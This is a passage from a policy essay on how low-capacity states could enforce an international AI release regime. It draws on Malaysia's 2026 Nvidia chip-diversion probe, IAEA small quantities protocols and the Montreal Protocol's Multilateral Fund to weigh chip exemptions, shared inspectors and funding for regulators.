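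### What enforcement took

Malaysian police opened an investigation in April 2025 into whether smugglers were using the country as a transit hub for AI chips. The trade ministry leads the investigation through a task force under the Strategic Trade Act. The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026) lists customs, the central bank, the tax authority and the communications regulator as the other agencies involved. A poor country has equivalents of most of these agencies, but fewer people in each who could trace a shipment through several shell companies.

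Progress was slow even with six agencies involved. After 19 months, the home minister declined to say whether investigators had found evidence for the allegations, according to Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin*. He called the case extremely complex. The trade minister said on 12 November that he could not see which law would let him investigate Speedmatrix if it had bought the chips for its own use in data centers. The next day, his ministry said it was checking with customs whether any of Speedmatrix's chips had left the country.

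Singapore has gone further with prosecutions. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports 41 new charges against a company director over the 917 servers. Prosecutors there brought the first cases under ordinary fraud law, alleging that the accused had lied to a supplier. Malaysia likewise treats giving customs false information about AI chips as a serious offense. Most low-capacity states already have laws against fraud and false customs declarations, so they could prosecute some chip smugglers without passing an AI law.

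Visiting data centers would not take many people. If two Malaysian officials spent two days at each of the 55 operating sites every quarter, the visits would take 880 working days a year, or about four full-time jobs. The staff would need some training to recognize the chips and would need to know how many each site should have.

"We do not even know who is importing these chips," Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament on 1 December, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He had asked the United States for a list of buyers and urged Nvidia to share its customer records. He was speaking 21 months after Malaysia began looking into the first allegations, whereas the draft agreement would allow 120 days for a full register.

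The United States will soon have much of the list that Johari wants. Sellers must file monthly reports on shipments to American-owned buyers in Malaysia, including the type and number of chips, and other buyers will appear in license applications. Sharing these records would take little effort and would help Malaysia more than another warning. But past cooperation is not encouraging, since Singapore's authorities said they had received only limited information or assistance from their American counterparts in their 2025 investigation.

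Companies also have customer information, but their checks have limits. Nvidia requires its cloud partners to collect some information about their customers and to cap Chinese business at 49% of their services. Gigabyte's customer gave it a signed promise, but the rack still ended up in Shanghai.

Malaysia is considering a law that would require companies planning data centers to disclose the operator, the location and the number of AI chips (*Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). This would begin to fill the gap left by the export permit. A small state could collect the same information with a one-page import form, preferably starting while it still has few data centers. The government would then know where the chips were, but not which models they ran.

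### Malaysia's account of its duties

On 13 November the Malaysian trade ministry said Malaysia "does not enforce unilateral export controls imposed by other countries". The ministry expected companies to take such controls into account and would not let anyone use Malaysia to get around them, but it would investigate under Malaysian law and on the available evidence. This position is reasonable, because the Malaysian government had no say in writing the American rules.

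Within 17 days, Malaysia went from declining to enforce foreign controls to telling its companies to obey them, though it still insisted on investigating the shipments itself. By 24 November its investment agency was preparing to advise every data center not to host, lease space to or serve the seven blacklisted companies. The next day the second finance minister said "We will comply" in an interview reported by The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. By the end of the month the government had directed data centers with advanced chips to follow the American rule.

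The American rule looks likely to cost Malaysia's economy little. In the worst case considered by CIMB, a Malaysian bank, data centers would face six months of disruption, builders would postpone a quarter of the capacity under construction, and economic growth would be 0.19 percentage points lower in 2027. The economy grew 5.5% in the third quarter of 2026.

The cost to particular companies was much larger and came sooner. YTL Power, which runs YTL's data centers, lost an eighth of its market value, or about $1.3 billion, in the first week of the scandal, before the new rule appeared. Its shares fell another 10.4% on the day The Rakyat Post reported Nvidia's halt. As with the financial grey list, investors reacted before anything was proven. Data centers and cloud projects made up more than a third of Malaysia's approved investment in the first nine months of 2026, so the government had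 a strong reason to settle the matter quickly.

American companies will probably benefit from the new license requirement because their subsidiaries in Malaysia are exempt. Analysts quoted by The Business Times expect demand to shift toward these subsidiaries and toward operators without Chinese ties. A host state that complies may therefore keep most of its investment but lose some of its independent companies. Negotiators of a release regime should expect supplier states to face the same temptation to write security rules that also protect their own industries.

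### American chips and Chinese models

Malaysia depends on American chips, but many of the best open models that its companies can run on them are Chinese. The November rule covers computing that data centers provide to Chinese companies, so it does not stop a Malaysian company from downloading Alibaba's Qwen and running it for local customers. If Alibaba itself rented the chips to serve the same customers, the data center might need an American license. Under China's draft controls, Alibaba might also need a Chinese license to put restricted weights on a foreign server, so a single contract in Johor could require permission from both governments.

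The threats to Malaysia concerned chips and rented computing. Neither Washington nor Beijing seems to have put comparable public pressure on a third country in 2026 over the other's open models. Beijing has promised easier technology exports to members of its new AI organization, but this is an inducement and does not require them to give up American models.

Washington could, however, use its control over chip exports to restrict models, for instance by refusing licenses to countries whose data centers offer a particular Chinese model. The published terms of the November rule do not do this, but Malaysia gave way within weeks over chips and would find such a demand hard to resist. It might remove the model, since its data centers cannot easily replace Nvidia's chips.

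Beijing has less leverage over countries that use China's open models. It can stop Chinese companies from publishing new versions, but it cannot take back the files that a Malaysian company has already downloaded. Losing access to new models would therefore affect users gradually, as their old versions fell behind, while losing access to chips can stop a construction project within a week.

American pressure could also push countries toward China. In early 2025, the newsletter From the New World argued that the diffusion rule would do this in the developing world, because Chinese companies could expand there freely while American ones waited for licenses. The rule never operated, so nobody can check the prediction. Malaysia's choice in November 2026 counts somewhat against it, but Malaysia already had American data centers to protect. A country without any might well prefer the supplier with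 fewer conditions.

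## Lighter duties and paid compliance in nuclear safeguards and the ozone treaty

Malaysia gave in to American pressure within weeks, partly because it had agencies that could pass the new rules on to its data centers. A government with very few officials may fail to comply no matter how hard others press it. Negotiators who want such a government to comply can give it less to do or pay for the work.

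The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states keep nuclear material out of weapons, has lightened the duties of roughly half the states it covers. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, gives developing countries extra time to comply and pays many of their costs.

### States with hardly any nuclear material

Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that have no nuclear weapons must sign a safeguards agreement, under which they report their nuclear material and admit inspectors. For a country whose only nuclear material is the uranium that shields a hospital's radiotherapy machine, most of this would be wasted effort. Such a country can sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends many of the agreement's detailed duties.

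According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2024), a state qualifies if it stays within the limits in paragraph 37 of the standard agreement. These include ten tonnes of natural uranium and a combined total of one kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium, with enriched uranium counted at less than its full weight.

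*How States Benefit from Amending or Rescinding Small Quantities Protocols* (Mayhew and Pirnavskaia, 2022) explains that the protocol's first standard text, from 1974, suspended all inspections and most reports, including the state's first report on the nuclear material it held. The IAEA granted the protocol if it knew of no reason to doubt that a state qualified, and then lacked the inspections and reports it needed to check.

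In 2005 the agency's Board of Governors approved a stricter text.

| | 1974 text | 2005 text |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | States within the limits and with no nuclear material in a facility | The same, unless the state has decided to build a nuclear facility |
| First report on nuclear material | Suspended | Required |
| Inspections | Suspended | Possible |

The board could not impose the new text on states that already had the old one, so each had to agree to it by exchanging letters with the agency. The revised text was in force for 69 countries by September 2021 and 78 by September 2023. In 2024, 15 states still had the original text, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The 78 and the 15 add up to 93 states with a protocol, about half of the 190 where the agency applied safeguards, though those two counts come from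 different dates.

An exchange of letters is among the smallest tasks an international body can give a foreign ministry, so workload alone cannot explain why 15 states had not completed one in almost 20 years. A state with no nuclear industry gained little by replying, and for a long time it lost nothing by not replying. The agency now says it can no longer draw a safeguards conclusion for these states (IAEA, 2025). That conclusion is its yearly judgment on whether a state's nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use.

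An AI regime could avoid this problem by giving every exemption an end date. If exemptions lapsed after five years unless the state renewed them, the regime could tighten the terms without waiting for every government to agree to the change.

### Saudi Arabia's exemption

Saudi Arabia had a small quantities protocol while it was planning to introduce nuclear energy. Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024(2) IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024) reports that the country still had not accepted the protocol's revised text in September 2023. That month, its energy minister announced that it had decided to give up the protocol and apply the full safeguards agreement.

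The 1974 text was flawed whether or not Saudi Arabia wanted a nuclear weapon. Under it, a government could plan a nuclear program, hire engineers and start building a facility while inspections remained suspended. The exemption ended only when the state passed the limits, brought nuclear material into a facility or chose to give up the protocol. Under the 2005 text, the decision to build a facility would have ended the exemption. The agency could ask Saudi Arabia to switch to the 2005 text but could not require it to.

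The exemption also went to a rich state with a large civil service, which did not need it. That state qualified on the same terms as a small island because eligibility under the protocol depends on how much nuclear material a state has, regardless of how many officials it can spare. This is defensible in nuclear safeguards, because a state with no material has little to inspect. But a regime designed to help low-capacity states in particular would need a second test, such as the income test now used for the financial grey list.

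### Help from the agency and from neighbors

The IAEA does much of the technical work itself. It reports that in 2024 its staff carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. A small state mainly needs an office that keeps accurate records and lets the inspectors in. The agency offers such offices training, advisory services and peer-review missions, and its *Safeguards in 2025* lists capacity building tailored to each state among its aims.

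Some neighboring countries also share inspectors, and Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* describes two such arrangements. Euratom, the European nuclear community, inspects sites in EU countries, while Argentina and Brazil inspect each other through a joint agency. Both operate in addition to IAEA safeguards, so neither by itself exempts a government from any visits.

A regional team could still save a good deal of labor under the draft agreement on data centers. Of the 17 officials in the hypothetical state with three chip clusters, seven handled registers, training reports and sales records. Five such states would need 35 people for this work, but a joint team of 12 might be enough, since an engineer who can read training code can do so for several countries. The total staff for the five states would then fall from 85 to 62.

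That would save only about a quarter, because each state would still need its own guards, lawyers and research agency. However, the 23 posts that disappear include most of those for scarce engineers. The team size of 12 is a guess, and the arrangement would save nothing if the United States and China insisted on repeating all the team's checks.

### An exemption below a chip limit

Negotiators could easily add an equivalent of the small quantities protocol to the draft agreement. A government would declare its chips once, admit inspectors when they had a reason to visit, and give notice before anyone in the country ordered enough chips to exceed a national limit. In return, the regime would suspend the 90-day registers and the continuous monitoring.

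Choosing the limit is harder. The table is based on the training speed that Scher and colleagues assume, and on the assumption that someone links all of a country's exempt chips together. Running Kimi K3 at 4 bits per parameter takes 18 H100s.

| National limit in H100s | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP, where the draft bans training | Copies of Kimi K3 the chips could run |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 0 |
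| 100 | 117 days | 5 |
| 300 | 39 days | 16 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 55 |

With a limit of 1,000, someone in an exempt state could finish a banned training run in under two weeks, and an inspector who visited once a year would probably miss it. A limit of 100 would give inspectors almost four months to detect the run. That seems a reasonable compromise if they also read the power meter. In a release regime, the last column matters more. Five copies of Kimi K3 could serve a sizable company or a criminal group, but hardly a whole country.

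The hypothetical state has 1,264 chips, which exceeds every limit in the table. A neighbor with only a university's 64 chips would qualify for the exemption under a 100-chip limit, and one part-time official could probably handle its declaration. The exemption would therefore help the many states with almost no chips, but a poor state with one commercial data center would not benefit and would have to rely on the regional team.

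The exemption should end sooner than the nuclear one does. A reactor takes years to build, so even a late warning leaves some time to respond, but a company can fill an existing data hall with servers in months. The Saudi case suggests ending the exemption when a company orders the chips rather than when it switches them on. The manufacturer could report the order.

The comparison with uranium does not hold for model files, because a state with no AI chips can still host a mirror and supply them to the world, while a state with no uranium has none to supply. An exemption based on a lack of chips can excuse a government from inspections and most reports, but not from taking down a prohibited model found on a local server.

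### Later deadlines and a fund

The ozone treaty applies the same final ban to every country but gives developing countries longer to meet it. Rich countries had to stop using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the best-known ozone-depleting chemicals, by 1996. Developing countries had to freeze their use in 1999, halve it by 2005 and end it by 2010. To qualify for the later dates, a developing country had to use less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs and related chemicals per person a year, according to *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026), a report by TEAP, the treaty's technical panel.

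The treaty's 198 members have kept this approach for newer chemicals. They are now phasing out hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which replaced CFCs, and cutting back hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced HCFCs but are powerful greenhouse gases. The last HFC cuts for developing countries are due in 2045 or 2047, depending on which group a country belongs to.

In 1990 the members also created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the agreed incremental costs of compliance, the extra costs the treaty causes. A refrigerator factory can claim for new equipment, patents, training and the early retirement of a working production line, but not for costs it would have had anyway. Richer members pay into the fund on the United Nations' scale of contributions, and no country pays more than 22% of the total.

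By the end of 2025 the fund had approved $4.38 billion for 10,363 projects in 144 countries, or nearly 300 projects a year. By comparison, the committee behind Resolution 1540 recently received five requests for help in a year. This comparison makes the ozone fund look more successful than it is, because the treaty involves factories with large bills to claim for. But the fund also pays for an official in each country whose job includes preparing the claims.

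### What an ozone office costs

This official works in a national ozone unit, usually a small office in the environment ministry. The fund has approved about $210 million for these units since 1992, or 5% of its spending. The money has gone to 146 countries, though Croatia and Romania no longer receive it. That averages roughly $42,000 per country per year.

Grants have since risen, and each unit now gets at least $60,000 a year. TEAP expects the whole program to need $44.9 million for 2027–2029, which averages about $104,000 a year for each of 144 units, including some fees for the UN agencies that manage the grants. In many poor countries, this would pay two officials and leave some money for travel.

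The UN Environment Programme also supports these officials through a team in each of its five regional offices. The teams help governments comply and bring ozone officers together to compare notes, at an expected cost of about $13 million a year. An officer who has never written an import rule can ask a colleague in a neighboring country who has. A low-capacity AI regulator would probably value this help as much as the money.

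Funding for cutting the chemicals themselves varies widely. The fund's plans for 2027 include $8 million for one project in India to control HFC-23, a greenhouse gas that factories release as a by-product. The countries that use the least were due to receive about $100,000 each in total for the first stage of their HFC plans. In countries with low use, the first installment for carrying out a plan was about as large as the grant for writing it.

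Small countries complain about this with some reason. At a meeting in July 2026, Cuba argued that fixed costs burden them more heavily, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). A course for customs officers costs much the same whether the country imports ten tonnes of refrigerant or a thousand. A fund for AI regulators should therefore pay for a minimum office before adding money for chips or data centers.

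### A smaller replenishment

Donors refill the fund every three years. They agreed on a record budget of $965 million for 2024–2026, but at a meeting in Kigali in November 2026 they set the 2027–2029 budget at $695 million. allAfrica's *Rwanda* reports that $360 million of this is new money and $335 million is left over from earlier years. The new money is the smallest amount for any three-year period since the fund began with $240 million in 1991, even before adjusting for inflation.

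Before the meeting, TEAP had estimated that developing countries would need between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion, according to an earlier allAfrica report. The agreed budget covers 41–57% of that. In July, the United States and Australia had argued that the previous budget far exceeded what countries needed. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had called the underspending a missed opportunity in its *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025). A large unspent balance is consistent with both views, since countries may have needed less or the fund may have approved good projects too slowly.

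Even a successful fund can shrink, so a ministry's AI office that depended entirely on donors could lose its staff after one bad negotiation. The regime should at least protect salaries, which would be a small part of the budget, before paying for anything else.

### Licenses, trade and penalties

Ozone officers have a fairly simple tool, a licensing system for imports and exports of the chemicals, which the treaty has required since an amendment in 1997. The ministry learns from the licenses who is importing what, which Malaysia's trade minister could not find out about AI chips.

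Licensing does not stop all smuggling. A group of civil society organizations complained at the Kigali meeting about illegal and mislabeled refrigerants across Africa, according to KBC's *Civil society calls for increased funding to implement Kigali Amendment*. African governments proposed better licensing systems and more training for customs and ozone officers. Nearly 30 years after the licensing amendment, these governments still need help with basic licensing and training, even for physical goods such as refrigerant cylinders.

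The treaty also restricts trade in the chemicals with countries outside it. This gave importers a reason to want their governments to join, and the fund made joining cheaper. Every UN member eventually joined the original treaty.

When a member of the ozone treaty misses a target, an implementation committee investigates and recommends how to bring the country back into compliance. The possible measures range from technical and financial help, through warnings, to suspension of the country's rights under the treaty. The members set up this procedure in 1992 and first suspended a country's trading rights in November 2025, when they stopped North Korea's trade in HCFCs.

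That penalty covers only the chemicals concerned. A release regime could likewise limit trade penalties to AI chips, which would spare exporters of clothing and other ordinary goods.

Vietnam's record under the ozone treaty shows what extra time and funding can achieve. Vietnam joined in 1994 and has since ended its use of CFCs, according to VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam's emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026), a report by the state news agency. Yet it is behind on its plan to get off the financial grey list. The two tasks differ too much to prove that help works better than pressure, but the contrast suggests that a government can look capable in one regime and incapable in another.

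### The CFC-11 that should not have been there

Paying for compliance did not guarantee it. Production of CFC-11, a gas once used to make insulating foam, should have ended worldwide by 2010. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions had been rising for several years. In 2019 researchers used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China.

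China had received money from the fund to give up CFCs. But the fund pays a factory once to convert, and a foam maker can save money every year by going back to CFCs if they are cheaper. China had far more inspectors than Ghana or Bangladesh but had failed to prevent this, and its reports under the treaty had not revealed it. After the findings, Chinese authorities stepped up enforcement and emissions fell again.

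Outsiders could detect the violation because CFC-11 has no natural source and drifts across borders. But they needed monitoring stations downwind, and much of the world has none. In 2025 experts selected ten locations where new monitoring might fill the gaps. The members are also trying to explain why measured emissions of HFC-23 differ from what governments report. This was one of the more contentious subjects at their November 2025 meeting, according to IISD, a research institute.

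Model weights leave no trace in the air, but a regime could still check some things from outside a country. Users must be able to find a public mirror, so a small international team could search for it from anywhere, without the host government's help. The team could also send test questions to commercial services and try to recognize a prohibited model from its answers, though fine-tuning would make this less reliable. Outsiders would have nothing to measure if a copy were on a private server.

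### Applying these devices to the four tasks

Together, the two regimes suggest how negotiators could lighten each of the tasks that a release regime might give to a low-capacity state.

| Task | How to lighten it | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Remove models at the hubs and keep one international list of mirrors | Copies that people send each other directly |
| Policing hosting and fine-tuning | Pay two officials to send removal notices, and send doubtful files to a regional laboratory | Private machines |
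| Reporting | Ask for one declaration, then notices of changes | Chips that the government does not know about |
| Inspection | Exempt states with few chips and share inspectors among the rest | Chips that arrive faster than inspectors |

Removing models from the hub resembles the ozone treaty's controls on production. Few developing countries make the controlled chemicals, and TEAP's estimates for HFC production and its by-products list only five: Argentina, China, India, Mexico and North Korea. Closing or converting their factories reduces the supply for everyone else. Open weights are similar before a company publishes them, because few developers can make the most capable models.

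The similarity ends once a model is published. Someone who wants to keep using a banned refrigerant has to keep buying it, which gives customs a chance to find each new cylinder, while a user needs only one copy of a model, and making that copy costs almost nothing. If a fund paid a hosting company to delete a model, the company could keep a copy on a disk without anyone knowing.

Substitutes also made the ozone treaty easier to accept, because a factory that changed its refrigerant could still sell refrigerators. Under an AI regime, most businesses could probably manage with a slightly weaker, permitted model. But the regime would tend to ban models because they were unusually capable, so some users would lose an ability that no lawful model had.

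Developing countries had 14 years longer than rich ones to give up CFCs. A delay that long would be reckless with AI. At the rate of improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, a training run that needs 59,000 chips today would need only one chip ten years from now. The trend may not last, but even a two-year delay would cut the number of chips needed by a factor of nine at that rate.

The harm from delay also depends on the task. Another year of CFC use did harm roughly in proportion to the amount used, but a country that let a mirror of a listed model stay online for another year could supply every other country. Low-capacity states could therefore have a year or two longer to set up registers and inspections, but all states should remove a listed model from public servers as soon as they receive a notice, which is also the duty that needs the fewest staff.

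### Money for regulators or access to AI

Basic enforcement would be cheap by the AI industry's standards. At $50,000 a year for each official, two officials in each of 144 countries would cost $14.4 million a year, close to what the ozone fund expects to spend on its national units. If 20 poor states with data centers also needed 17 inspection staff each, that would add $17 million. The total of $31.4 million is less than 0.01% of what the four largest American technology companies spent on AI in 2025. The salaries and the number of states are guesses, and a laboratory for testing models would cost extra.

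Offers to developing countries have tended to concern sharing the benefits of AI. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to do this: sharing resources such as computing power, giving access to AI systems, and transferring part of the profits. It suggests that access could depend on whether a country follows safety rules. A government could spend transferred profits on inspectors, but neither the paper nor the draft agreement sets money aside for them.

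Access to AI could persuade a government to sign without making it better able to enforce the rules. A ministry with free use of a powerful model would still need someone to visit the hosting companies. Dennis and colleagues also acknowledge that tying access to compliance could let powerful states coerce weaker ones. A country that lost an enforcement grant would lose two officials, but if donors cut off an AI service that its hospitals relied on, patients would suffer for a failure in the telecommunications ministry.

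Both kinds of money may still be necessary. Dennis and colleagues count open-source models among the ways to share access to AI, and a release regime would restrict some of these models. A university in Ghana that can now download a model for free might then need a paid account with a foreign company. The price of that account would be the nearest equivalent to the incremental cost that the ozone fund covers, and across a whole economy such accounts could easily cost more than the salaries of the officials who enforce the ban.
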